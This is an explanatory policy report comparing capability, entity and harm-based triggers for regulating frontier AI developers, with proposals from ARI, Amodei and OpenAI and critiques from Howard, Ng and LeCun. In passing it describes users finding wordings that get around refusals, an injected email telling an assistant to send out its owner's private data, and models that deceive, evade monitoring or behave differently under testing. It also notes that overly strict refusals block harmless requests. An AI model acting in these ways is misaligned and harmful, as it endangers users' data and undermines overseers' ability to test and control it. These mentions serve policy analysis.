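# Proportionate Regulation of Frontier AI Developers: What Should Trigger Binding Rules, and Whether Rules Drive Away Investment and Talent

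## What a binding rule on AI developers consists of

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. "General-purpose" means the same model can write computer code, summarize a contract, answer chemistry questions and operate other programs. Few companies can build one. *What Are Frontier AI Models?* (Sexton, 2026) listed seven in May, one each from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI, and successors have already replaced several of them.

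Frontier developers, the companies that train these models, are subject to the same fraud, contract and consumer protection law as any other business. Legislatures are now adding duties specific to AI. Much of the argument is about whether those duties should begin when a model becomes capable enough, when someone uses a model to do harm, or when the developer grows large enough.

### The stages of a model's life

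*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) sets out the stages of AI development, which often overlap and which different companies may carry out. Developers and data workers first collect text, images and other material, much of it from the internet, and filter out duplicates and some harmful content. In the next stage, pre-training, the developer feeds this material through a neural network, a web of simple processing units whose connections have adjustable strengths called weights. An algorithm changes the weights when the network makes mistakes. Pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips, which the developer owns or rents. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model.

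Post-training then refines the result with more specialized examples and rewards for good answers. Developers alternate between post-training and testing until the model performs as intended. Some tests check whether the model is dangerous. In 2025, several companies added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help a novice develop a biological weapon. Building a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

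A developer turns a model into a product by combining it with other software, such as a chat window, web access and filters that block harmful requests. The result is an AI system. Bengio and colleagues give GPT-5 as an example of a model and ChatGPT as an example of a system.

Employees of the company that trained a new model are often the first to use it, which is called internal deployment. According to *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025), Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 all appear to have been used internally before release, and a developer may also keep a model in-house permanently. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers increasingly use highly capable models internally to automate AI research, with limited outside oversight. Drug regulators know more about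 a product before its release. According to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026), a pharmaceutical company must send the US Food and Drug Administration its trial plans and results before and during testing, so the regulator knows a good deal about a drug before it goes on sale.

A developer can release a model externally by keeping it on its own computers and letting outsiders use it through a website or a software connection, which allows the developer to watch for misuse and cut off access. It can also publish the weights. Anyone can then download, run and alter this "open-weight" model, and the developer cannot recall it. In both cases, other companies build products on the model, such as customer-service chatbots, and their customers use them. The chip owner, developer, product company and user all influence what the model does, and a legislature could place a duty on any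 of them.

### Trigger, duty and sanction

A binding rule has three parts. The trigger is the fact that brings a company, a model or a use under the rule. The duty is the conduct the rule then requires, and the sanction is the penalty for not complying. The Regulatory Review's *Regulation’s Four Core Components* (2012) divides regulation slightly differently, into regulator, target, command and consequences. On either account, the requirements and penalties matter only once someone falls under the rule.

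*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), by the US advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), proposes a federal law with a trigger, duties and sanctions. A company would meet the trigger if it had trained, or begun to train, a model with at least 10²⁶ operations of training compute and had also spent at least $100 million on training AI models in the past year. It would then have to publish a safety framework that meets federal standards, admit government examiners, and file confidential quarterly reports on how far it has automated its own research. The sanctions include penalties and, in an emergency, an order to halt development or withdraw a model. Such an order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it.

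The choice of trigger determines who has to comply with a rule, and so who first bears the burden. A government that wants fewer road deaths could require every new car model to pass a crash test before sale. The manufacturer would pay for the testing and pass part of the cost on to buyers, including those who would never have crashed. A speed limit would cost the manufacturer almost nothing, but drivers would face longer journeys and fines. The government could also require any manufacturer above a certain sales volume to employ engineers who investigate defects across its whole range. A workshop that builds forty sports cars a year would be exempt from that rule, even if its cars were very fast.

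AI rules can impose costs on companies they don't directly regulate, a complication that Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) raise in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*. Supporters of regulating uses say that this leaves developers free to experiment, while supporters of regulating models say that it puts the burden on a few developers and leaves everyone else free to use the technology. But if banks and hospitals have to write an impact assessment each time they use an AI system, some will not use AI, and developers will lose customers even though the requirement doesn't apply to them.

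Ball and Ramakrishnan also distinguish a law's trigger from its duties, which people often conflate. A law could apply to any company that has trained a single model above some level of compute, but regulate practices that have little to do with that model, such as how the company screens employees who might steal its research. Someone may therefore support a law's duties but object to its trigger, or the reverse.

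### Three kinds of trigger

A capability-based trigger depends on what a model can do, which a regulator can test directly or estimate from a proxy such as training compute. An entity-based trigger depends on the company, for instance its revenue or research spending. A harm-based trigger depends on a use that causes or directly threatens harm, regardless of the model involved.

The facts behind these triggers become known at different times, which limits the duties that a legislature can attach to each trigger. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), a study that California's governor requested, notes that a developer can estimate training compute before training starts. The developer can learn how a model performs on tests only once the model exists, and how it affects the public only after release. A rule on choosing training data makes little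 sense if a company learns only after release that the rule applied to it. A company's past spending is on its books before it trains a new model.

Outsiders must also be able to check whether a rule applies to a company. Bommasani and colleagues cite an earlier New York AI rule that let companies decide for themselves whether it covered them, and warn that such a rule may fail because companies conclude that it does not. Outsiders can check test results by repeating the test, but checking training compute may require access to records of what the chips were doing.

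Some thresholds don't fit neatly under any of the three headings. The European Union places extra duties on online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, and a legislature could count an AI model's users in the same way. User numbers give some information about the company and about how much damage a fault could do, but none about what the model can do.

People use "harm-based" for two kinds of law. One kind prohibits a harmful use. The Take It Down Act, a US federal law, makes it a crime to distribute intimate images of people without their consent. Sexton praises it for holding perpetrators to account without imposing impractical restrictions on the tools they used. Such a rule can apply before anyone has been injured, just as a driver can get a speeding ticket on an empty road.

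Liability is the duty to compensate a victim after harm has happened, and it can extend beyond the user to the company that made the product. The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, has drafted a model bill for US states on product liability for frontier models. Assigning liability is difficult largely because other companies can come between the developer and the injured person, so the bill defines a "substantial alteration" as a change by someone other than the developer that materially affects a model's capabilities, among other things.

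A person can favor rules on harmful uses and oppose developer liability, or the reverse. An investor might want the police to pursue fraudsters and leave AI companies alone, while a safety campaigner might want developers to pay for the damage their models do. Both might say they want to regulate harm, but they disagree about almost everything that matters to a developer.

### Proportionality and the two errors

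Nearly everyone in this debate says they want proportionate rules. The Bletchley Declaration, which the United States and other governments signed at a 2023 AI safety summit, calls for a "pro-innovation and proportionate" approach. Bommasani and colleagues take "proportionate" to mean that obligations match the risk, that companies have the resources to meet them, and that they do not curb innovation.

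Lawyers, particularly in Europe, use a stricter test with three parts. A rule must be suitable, meaning that it serves its aim. It must be necessary, meaning that nothing less burdensome would serve the aim as well. Finally, its benefits must justify the burden it imposes.

A duty to publish a safety framework can be challenged in three ways. ARI objects that the state laws imposing this duty do not guarantee that the framework is adequate, which is a doubt about suitability. A critic might question the duty's necessity, arguing that requiring developers to report serious incidents would protect the public equally well for less money. Another might accept that frameworks reduce the risk a little but think the reduction is too small to justify the engineers' time they take.

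That last judgment is especially hard for frontier models because it requires estimating harms that have mostly not occurred. Bengio and colleagues call this difficulty an "evidence dilemma". Capabilities grow quickly while evidence about risk arrives slowly, so a government may entrench ineffective measures if it acts early or leave the public exposed if it waits.

Even a well-chosen duty does damage if its trigger applies it to the wrong things. A trigger is over-inclusive when it covers harmless things and under-inclusive when it misses dangerous ones, and identifying either error requires knowing the rule's purpose. *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, which takes both terms from the legal scholar Frederick Schauer, illustrates them with a sign that bans vehicles from a park. The ban is over-inclusive if its purpose is to spare visitors diesel fumes, because it keeps out electric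 cars, and under-inclusive if its purpose is to stop loud music, because people can carry speakers in by hand.

Some error of both kinds is usually worth accepting in exchange for a clear rule. A speed limit of 55 miles per hour catches some safe drivers and misses some dangerous ones, but it is far easier to obey and enforce than an instruction to "drive safely". However, people can arrange their affairs to stay under a clear line. US banks must report transactions above $10,000, and, as Toner and Fist noted after a series of workshops on frontier AI in 2023, many customers responded by splitting large payments into small ones. Developers would have a similar reason to count their compute in ways that keep the total below a threshold.

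Whether a rule joins its tests with "or" or "and" can greatly affect which models it covers. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* traces how this changed in SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. The May 2024 version covered a model if it used more than 10²⁶ operations in training *or* could reasonably be expected to perform as well as a 2024 model of that size. The performance test was meant to cover capable models that fell below the compute threshold as developers learned to get more from less compute. After complaints that the bill would stifle innovation, legislators dropped that test. The final version covered a model only if it passed the compute threshold *and* cost more than $100 million to train. The cost test was meant to keep the rule from covering models that small companies could afford to train as compute got cheaper.

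The word "frontier" is ambiguous, and this affects how rules are drafted. Toner and Fist distinguish models at the current cutting edge from models above some fixed level of risk. A model leaves the cutting edge as the field advances, but it remains just as able to help someone make a weapon. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, wants legal definitions to change with the technology so that they cover only the relatively few models whose capabilities warrant exceptional regulation. A threshold that never rises would eventually cover too many models for that purpose. But if the aim is to guard against a fixed level of danger, raising the threshold would exempt dangerous models.

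### Who wants which trigger

Support for capability-based triggers comes mainly from researchers and advocacy groups concerned with severe risks from advanced AI. Anderljung and Korinek (2024), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, argue for oversight, reporting requirements and risk management aimed at the most advanced systems. Regulating harmful uses is popular with investors, developers of open-weight models and some prominent scientists. The AI researchers Andrew Ng and Yann LeCun and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz have argued that the law should govern applications, not the underlying technology. A wider skepticism about new technology law supports their position. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) describes the call for new statutes and agencies as a reflex that runs from the printing press to generative AI.

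Entity-based triggers have fewer supporters, mostly legal and policy scholars. Ball and Ramakrishnan, who argue for them at length, give the example of a trigger set at $1 billion a year in spending on advanced AI research and development. The approaches overlap, since Ball and Ramakrishnan would also keep some rules on uses, and ARI's blueprint combines a compute test with a spending test.

They disagree partly over values, such as how much risk to accept for faster progress, but much of the disagreement is factual. A law that applies only after a harmful use comes too late if dangerous properties arise in training, or cause damage while the model is in use only inside the company. Rules on training burden research and add little safety if the danger lies mostly in what people choose to do with a model. Capability-based rules that rely on compute work only if compute identifies the dangerous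 models reasonably well. Liability can replace prior rules only where a court could identify the responsible company and that company could pay. Weighing any rule against its burden requires knowing how much compliance costs a developer and whether investors and researchers leave when a government imposes the rule.

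## The case for rules triggered by a model's capabilities

In a July 2023 paper, Anderljung, Korinek and 22 other researchers from universities, think tanks and companies including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft argued that governments should regulate the most capable models from the training stage onward. Most AI laws and proposals at the time regulated AI's use in particular settings, such as policing or critical infrastructure. The researchers saw value in such rules but thought they would miss some of the most severe risks.

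Their proposal covers general-purpose models that *could* have capabilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety, such as helping a non-expert make a new biological weapon, mounting a catastrophic cyberattack or evading human control through deception. They chose "could" because developers would have to follow many of the proposed rules before anyone knew whether a model was dangerous.

The proposal leaves out specialized systems, even very dangerous ones. Researchers set a drug-discovery program to look for toxic molecules, and it produced more than 40,000 candidates, including known chemical weapons. A legislature can regulate such a program by its purpose because anyone who builds one can foresee what it will do, whereas the developer of a general-purpose model may not know which abilities it will have.

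### Unexpected abilities, weak safeguards and copying

Models' average error in predicting text falls smoothly as developers add compute and data, but their scores on a particular task can stay near zero for several generations and then climb steeply. Anderljung and Korinek cite sudden gains in modular arithmetic, unscrambling words and answering questions in Farsi.

Skeptics reply that some of these jumps come from all-or-nothing scoring. If a task has a ten-digit answer, a model that gets each digit right 80% of the time gets the whole answer right about 11% of the time. At 95% per digit, that rises to about 60%, so steady improvement on digits looks like a jump on whole answers. But many dangerous tasks are all-or-nothing too. Someone following a long laboratory protocol may need every step to work, so a gradual gain in the model's reliability could abruptly change what that person can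 achieve.

Abilities can also appear after release. Customers train a model further on their own data, connect it to search engines and other programs, or find that it solves harder problems when they ask it to reason step by step. Nobody can test a general-purpose model on everything it might do, and some models behave differently in tests than in use.

Some capabilities matter before a model is released. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic disclosed that unreleased Claude models had found a new way to attack the mathematics behind encryption standards meant to protect privacy for decades. The attack needs an impractical amount of computing power, but *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that it alarmed cryptographers enough that they formed an emergency review group. A rule that applied only after a harmful use would not have covered those models.

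The second part of the 2023 argument is that safeguards can fail. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but users search for wordings that get around the refusals. An attacker can also hide instructions in material the model reads, such as an email that tells an AI assistant to send out its owner's private data. Stricter refusals can block harmless requests too, because the same request can be harmless or harmful depending on facts the model cannot see. For example, a company might want persuasive copy for a staff newsletter, while a propagandist might want it for a disinformation campaign. Developers also cannot design safeguards against abilities they have not discovered.

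Finally, models can spread beyond their developers. Running a leading model costs much less than training it, so far more people can misuse one than could build one. In February 2023 Meta gave approved researchers the weights of its language model LLaMA, and within about a week users had posted copies on several websites. The next month, researchers at Stanford used an OpenAI model's answers to turn LLaMA into an imitation of ChatGPT for less than $600. They took their version offline over concerns about cost and safety, but the instructions for rebuilding it stayed public. Thieves could also steal a model before its release.

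Anderljung and Korinek acknowledge that such examples may not be typical and that some copying is harmless or useful. Other researchers reproduced AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, about two years later, which gave biologists a free counterpart. Releasing models openly also lets academics study them and hold developers to account.

These problems make one another worse. A developer that does not know about a dangerous ability will not guard against it, and once outsiders hold copies of the model, neither the developer nor a government can take the ability back. Punishment after the fact also works poorly on criminals and hostile governments, who cause the most concern and are the least likely to obey. The developer, however, is easy to find and can change or withhold the model before it spreads. The paper concludes that regulation should begin in development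 and continue through release and beyond. This argument holds even if the next model proves harmless, provided nobody could have known beforehand that it was harmless or recalled it if it had been dangerous.

Under the standards that the paper proposes, the burden on developers would depend on what testing found. Developers would assess each frontier model for dangerous capabilities and let outside experts examine it. The results would determine whether they could release the model freely, release it with added safeguards or not release it at all. They would repeat the assessment if important new information emerged after release. The authors also consider licensing and warn that excessive regulation could stifle innovation.

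All of this supports closer scrutiny of some models but doesn't show which ones. The authors concede that their definition of a frontier model is too imprecise for a regulator to use.

### Risk, capability and compute thresholds

A regulator could base the threshold for binding rules on risk, capability or compute. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) explains how these types of threshold relate.

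Other industries have long used risk thresholds, which are limits on the likelihood and severity of harm. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent a plane from flying on and landing safely should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. British nuclear regulators treat a risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant per year, and as broadly acceptable below one in a million. An AI equivalent might require that a model not raise the likelihood of a given amount of cybercrime damage by more than a set number of percentage points.

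A capability threshold triggers rules based on what a model can do, such as giving a novice substantial help in making a biological weapon. The company or regulator can test for this, whereas the chance of an actual attack depends on how many people would try, what else they would need and who might stop them.

A risk threshold can help set a capability threshold. Suppose, using invented numbers, that ten people a year attempt a biological attack, and each has a one in 100,000 chance of success without AI. The yearly chance of a successful attack is then about 0.01%. If the regulator will accept an increase of no more than 0.01 percentage points, a model may at most double each attacker's chance. The capability threshold is therefore the amount of help that would double a novice's chance of success. Researchers could estimate it by comparing how novices perform on safe substitute tasks with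 and without the model.

The answer depends heavily on the assumptions. If 100 people would try instead of ten, the same limit allows the model to raise each person's chance by only a tenth as much. Because estimates of AI risk are still so unreliable, Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, but base decisions mainly on capability. They still want someone to state the acceptable risk openly. When they wrote, companies had published capability thresholds without saying how much risk they would tolerate, so outsiders could not tell whether the thresholds kept risk to an acceptable level. Koessler and colleagues think regulators have the most legitimacy to set that level, which involves weighing harms against benefits and deciding how much to spend on prevention.

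The number of operations that sets a compute threshold, by contrast, cannot be calculated from an acceptable level of risk or from a dangerous ability. Koessler and colleagues call training compute "a very imperfect proxy for risk" and would use it only as a first filter to identify models that deserve closer examination. A model above the threshold may prove harmless when tested.

### Why laws use training compute

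Compute makes a convenient filter because a developer can work it out before training, from two choices it has to make anyway. The usual estimate is

C = 6ND

where C is training compute, N is the number of parameters (chiefly the adjustable weights) and D is the number of tokens, the words or pieces of words in the training data. For each token, the network multiplies each weight by a number and adds the result to a running total, which makes two operations per weight. Working out how to adjust the weights takes roughly four more. Multiplying these six operations by the number of weights and the number of tokens gives the total.

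Take a model with 10¹² parameters, or one trillion, and 2×10¹³ tokens of training data:

C = 6 × 10¹² × 2×10¹³ = 1.2×10²⁶ operations.

A model with a tenth as many parameters and the same data needs a tenth of the compute:

C = 6 × 10¹¹ × 2×10¹³ = 1.2×10²⁵ operations.

Only the larger model would exceed the 10²⁶ threshold in ARI's proposal, but both would exceed the EU AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵. Either developer could work this out with simple arithmetic months before training began.

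An inspector could check the figure afterwards from the number of chips, their speed and how long they ran. If each chip performs 4×10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 100,000 chips perform 4×10¹⁹, and the larger model takes three million seconds, or about 35 days, to train. The smaller one takes about three and a half days. If a developer ran that many chips for a month but reported the smaller figure, the inspector would have reason to question it.

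The formula covers a single pass through the pre-training data, so a regulator has to add any compute the developer uses in post-training. If a model uses only some of its parameters for each token, N includes only those.

In 2023, Anderljung and Korinek suggested a figure of 10²⁶ operations, which perhaps exceeded the compute used to train any model at the time. They expected the definition to need refinement, since better data and algorithms can also produce a leading model. Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, has since said that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ operations to train. His statement appears in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心.

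### Testing capability directly

A law could apply to any model that shows dangerous capabilities in testing, rather than use training compute as a proxy for danger. The test might measure whether the model can find and exploit flaws in well-defended software, or whether novices using the model outperform novices using only a search engine. Some companies already base their own rules on capabilities. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its internal safety rules, links specific capabilities to specific safety measures. A capability trigger would cover dangerous models and exempt harmless ones, regardless of how much compute they took to train.

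The drawback is that this kind of trigger can reward developers for not testing their models. If two companies have identical models, one that spends months searching for dangerous abilities and finds one will take on expensive duties, while one that runs no tests will owe nothing. US law gives people selling older houses a similar incentive, because they must tell buyers about any lead paint they know of but need not test for it.

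A developer can also test without trying very hard. Its staff might leave out the tools that real users would connect, ask each question only once, or skip further training on the relevant subject. The result would be genuine but understate what the model can do. Koessler and colleagues see the same weakness in risk thresholds, which may encourage companies to produce artificially low risk estimates.

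Legislators can reduce the problem by requiring tests of every model that exceeds a compute threshold, so that developers cannot gain an exemption by not testing. The findings alone would then decide which safeguards each model needed. Koessler and colleagues would combine the thresholds in this way, although a dangerous model that used little compute would escape the initial filter. A law can also cover abilities that a developer should reasonably have expected, as the May 2024 version of SB 1047 did, or assign the testing to outsiders. Outside testers need enough access and skill to bring out a model's full abilities, and a test that finds no dangerous abilities cannot prove that a model is safe.

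A newer proposal would measure general ability rather than any particular danger. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested that developers compare models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of eight means that the model is on average as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among eight equally likely ones. Pretraining loss is the logarithm of perplexity, and lower is better for both. Pachocki published OpenAI's figures going back to GPT-3.5. He proposed that developers adopt common limits based partly on perplexity, and not cross one until they could understand and monitor their models' behavior well enough.

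Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 with the company's corresponding data in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He finds loss useful for research, partly because it helps forecast how strong a model will be after pre-training, but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 gives the details in *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026).

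Loss does not reflect the effects of reinforcement learning, the part of post-training in which rewards teach a model to solve problems and write code. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but they score 127 and 142.5 on a general capability measure that Anthropic uses. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137 to o3's 149. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

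Developers might also be able to game the limit, at almost no cost, by changing the training method in ways that worsen the loss figure without weakening the model. A limit on pre-training alone would encourage companies to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely than pre-training to produce models that act against their developers' intentions. Anthropic has evidence that flaws in its own reinforcement learning exercises contributed to some recent incidents.

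Kaplan would keep loss as one measure and add the finished model's general ability, its ability to evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research. These additions would tell regulators more about a model, but they bring back the incentive problem, because a developer can easily calculate loss, while finding out whether a model can evade monitoring takes serious effort.

### What the developers proposed in 2026

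By mid-2026 the leaders of three large developers had asked for regulation of this kind. Constantin (2026), in *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation*, compared the plans that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic had published over five weeks. All three wanted independent outsiders to test frontier models before release, and none proposed to regulate AI in general. All three also wanted a single US-led body to set standards, certify compliance and restrict access to models it judged too dangerous.

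They disagreed about how much power the government should have. Amodei wanted a federal agency, modeled on the Federal Aviation Administration, that could block a release. Until then, Anthropic and other advocates of safety rules had mostly pursued smaller steps such as transparency laws. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei (2026) wrote that these steps had felt like all that was possible but were insufficient.

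In September, Amodei (2026) went beyond calling for testing before release, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers should slow the improvement of their models so that work on preventing risks could keep up. At the end of that month, the leading developers signed a voluntary accord at the White House. VandeHei and Allen noted that no new law had followed by December 2.

On November 30, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined what a law should contain. The commentator Parekh (2026), in *AI*, summarizes its five parts, which would apply only to companies at or near the frontier:

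- The developer would assess the risks each time it began to train a frontier model or use one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
- The government or licensed third parties would test models, with the power to block training as well as release.
- Outside evaluators would work inside the company with access similar to an employee's, much as bank supervisors do.
- A significantly more capable model would have to wait before it could help improve the next one.
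- Capability thresholds would block the training or deployment of models whose safety and security had not improved to match.

Unlike the three earlier plans as Constantin describes them, this framework covers models that stay inside the company. A test before release does not cover a model that the developer never releases but uses to build a stronger one.

The waiting period, which Amodei would set at 60 to 90 days, is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems at an increasing pace. In an extreme case, a new generation of models might take six months to build, with each generation halving the time needed for the next. The intervals would be six months, three months, six weeks and so on, so any number of generations could arrive within a year. Requiring every model to wait 90 days before contributing to its successor would limit this to about four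 generations a year, while a 60-day wait would allow about six.

Nobody has yet observed such a sequence. Amodei said that models cannot yet build their successors without human involvement, but could soon become able to. However, METR, a nonprofit that assesses AI models, found in November that Anthropic's models were already improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026).

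The rule would need to define "significantly more capable". Otherwise, a developer could avoid the waiting period by dividing one large improvement into several small ones. Comparing each model with the last one that completed a waiting period would close that loophole, but regulators would still need a measure of capability that developers could not easily manipulate.

OpenAI published its own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, the same day. In it, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman argue for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits would change over time, and developers would have to show that their safeguards were sufficient before passing each one. Altman and Brockman would want such limits even for AI that reliably did what its developers intended, because AI far beyond human understanding might also be beyond human control.

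In *People must remain in control of the future*, the education technologist Downes (2026) dismissed this as a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. His objection has some merit, because a limit that moves whenever safeguards are "sufficient" restrains a developer only if someone else decides what is sufficient. Under Amodei's outline, the government or licensed testers make that decision.

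Hassabis, by then Google DeepMind's chair, was less specific in November. He endorsed British prime minister Andy Burnham's call for a global pact based on the principle that humans must always control AI.

Someone can support these rules and still want companies to be liable for harm. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes with approval Amodei's statement that complying with an AI law should not protect a company from claims over harm it causes through carelessness. Amodei also rejects the view that liability would be enough without regulation.

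David Sacks, who co-chairs the US president's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that large companies would use the rules to shut out smaller competitors. Anthropic has begun to restrain itself without a law. It postponed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and moved staff to security and monitoring. It also adopted a 14-day waiting period during which safety and security researchers can use a new model but those working to make future models more capable cannot. The shortest wait Amodei recommends for everyone is more than four times as long.

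## The case for regulating harmful uses instead of research

The AI researcher Jeremy Howard replied to Anderljung and Korinek within the month. *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (Howard, 2023) urged governments to regulate the use of models but not their training. Andrew Ng, Yann LeCun and Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) take much the same position, but their reasons differ, and some are stronger than others.

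### A general-purpose tool

Howard argues that developing a model cannot be harmful in itself. A model is a mathematical function that takes in a list of numbers and returns another list, and it has no effect until someone connects the output to something, such as a chat window or a power station's controls. A developer also cannot guarantee that a general-purpose device will never help anyone do harm. For example, nobody knows how to build a computer that can be used to write a letter to a bank but not a blackmail note.

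Altering a model after release also takes little time compared with training it. *What policy makers need to know about AI* (Howard, 2024) gives the example of Qwen 2 72B, a Chinese open-weight model that described Taiwan as an inseparable part of China. Other programmers retrained it in about 0.03% of the time its original training had taken, and the new version called Taiwan a sovereign state whose status is in dispute. A regulator who had tested the original would have learned little about how the altered version would answer. Anderljung and Korinek, however, see this ease of alteration as a reason to examine a model before outsiders can copy it.

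*Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum* (December 2023) compares AI to the electric motor. Ng concedes that a 100-horsepower motor can do more damage than a blender's 2-horsepower motor, but says either could run a dangerous medical device or the machinery in a bioweapons lab. Governments therefore regulate medical devices and weapons rather than motors. Ng thinks a law based on training compute makes as little sense as one based on horsepower, since a small model can also give bad medical advice or write disinformation.

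The comparison works well for harms like these, which a weak model can cause as easily as a strong one, but less well for harms that only the strongest models can cause. A more capable model may teach a bomb-maker the chemistry they lack, while a bigger motor only gives them more force.

Ng also thinks the catastrophes that motivate rules on models are very unlikely. He estimated the chance of human extinction in the next hundred years by multiplying three guesses: less than 1 in 1,000 that a leading AI system adopts a goal that involves wiping out humanity, less than 1 in 100 that other systems fail to raise the alarm or stop it, and less than 1 in 100 that the system gains the means to do it.

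1/1,000 × 1/100 × 1/100 = 1/10,000,000

Ng called his assumptions debatable and offered the calculation mainly to show the method. The result depends heavily on those assumptions. If each step is ten times more likely, the probability is 1 in 10,000, a thousand times his figure. The steps may also be correlated, because a system able to acquire such means would probably be good at avoiding detection.

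### Who gains from rules on research

LeCun's main concern is how the rules would affect competition. In October 2023, when he was Meta's chief AI scientist, he told the Financial Times that regulating AI research and development was "incredibly counterproductive", according to PYMNTS's *Meta Science Chief Says AI Still Has Much to Learn*. He accused supporters of such regulation of seeking regulatory capture in the name of safety.

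LeCun repeated the point in January 2026, after leaving Meta, in evidence to a group of British parliamentarians. CFA Institute's *AI Strategy After the LLM Boom* (2026) includes extracts. He sees the biggest risk as a few companies controlling the AI assistants through which people get their information. He says people need a wide choice of assistants for the same reason they need a wide choice of news media, and he thinks rules on research would help the largest companies shut out competitors.

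They could do so because much of the cost of a rule is the same for every company. If a safety assessment costs $2 million, it takes 10% of the budget of a startup that spends $20 million a year and 0.01% of the budget of a company that spends $20 billion. A legislature can spare the startup by setting a high threshold, as ARI does with its $100 million spending test. That helps less if the startup builds its product on a large company's open-weight model, because that company may stop publishing the weights if the law makes it responsible for what others do with them.

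Howard also worries that rules on development would concentrate access to AI, because a developer that must guarantee safety can only keep the full model to itself and offer the public a restricted service. He argues that such rules will have been unnecessary if AI is only moderately useful, and that if it becomes the most powerful technology in history, they will have reserved it for a few companies and anyone who steals it from them. Enforcement would also be intrusive, because ordinary gaming computers contain the same kind of chips that train models, and owners can pool these computers over the internet.

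But the concentration that Howard fears has causes other than regulation. He noted in 2024 that OpenAI had published few if any significant language models for years. No law required it to withhold its models, and developers have commercial reasons to sell access to a model instead of giving it away. Rules on development could make the concentration worse, but avoiding such rules would not open up the leading models.

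People on each side of this argument have money at stake. Andreessen Horowitz invests in AI companies, Ng runs an investment firm called AI Fund, and Meta was publishing the weights of its models when LeCun spoke in 2023. Howard pointed out that many of the 2023 paper's authors had ties to OpenAI and Google, which could comply with licensing more easily than most. *Andreessen Horowitz is shaping AI policy* (Johnston, 2026), a critical survey by the Midas Project, an advocacy group, reports that Andreessen Horowitz helped launch a $100 million political fund. These interests are a reason to check the arguments closely, but they don't show which ones are wrong.

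### The precedents in computing law

In *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development*, Matt Perault (2025) of Andreessen Horowitz observes that if someone attacks another person with a hammer, the law punishes the attacker and does not tell manufacturers how to make hammers. He says lawmakers treated the internet the same way, placing no duties on the development of TCP/IP, the rules by which computers exchange data, or of the protocols behind websites and email. Anyone could build on these protocols, and people who used what they built to break the law were liable.

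The case for regulating uses instead of research depends a good deal on the choice of precedents. Governments regulate how manufacturers make cars, aircraft and drugs, because a buyer cannot judge the danger and a mistake can kill many people before anyone notices. A frontier model has many uses, like a hammer, but its maker may not know all its effects, which is also true of drugs.

Even in computing, the record is mixed. Martin Casado, a partner at the same firm, thinks the extension of "lawful intercept" rules to computer systems worked. These rules require network operators to design their equipment so that police with legal authority can listen in. He also thinks US export limits on computer chips have probably done some good, and those limits apply before a buyer has done anything wrong. He counts attempts to put secret entry points into phones and encryption among the failures. His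 examples suggest that some controls on the technology work and others don't, which is a weaker claim than Perault's.

### Marginal risk

In *a16z partner Martin Casado: Base AI policy on evidence, not existential angst*, Casado (2024) proposes reserving new policy for marginal risks that are different enough in kind to need it. Marginal risk is the danger that a model adds to what people could already do with existing tools. A chatbot that recites instructions for making a poison adds almost none if a search engine finds the same instructions in the same time. Casado's example of a risk different in kind is the internet worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to the next, which had no real counterpart before computers were connected.

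Until researchers understand AI's marginal risk, Casado would rely on the rules that already govern computer systems. He cites two false alarms. In 2019 many people thought OpenAI's GPT-2 was too dangerous to release, but companies have since offered far stronger models, which he thinks have had minimal effect on security threats. Commentators also warned that fabricated videos would sway the 2024 US presidential election, but he had not seen one meaningful example.

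Both cases are evidence against predictions about particular models, and neither bears directly on later models. How risky a new model looks also depends on what it is compared with. In a hypothetical example, each of ten successive models raises a novice's chance of completing an attack by 20% over the model before it. No single release looks alarming, but after the tenth the chance is about six times (1.2¹⁰) what it was at the start. Casado's comparison of AI with existing computer systems avoids this problem only if those systems exclude earlier AI models.

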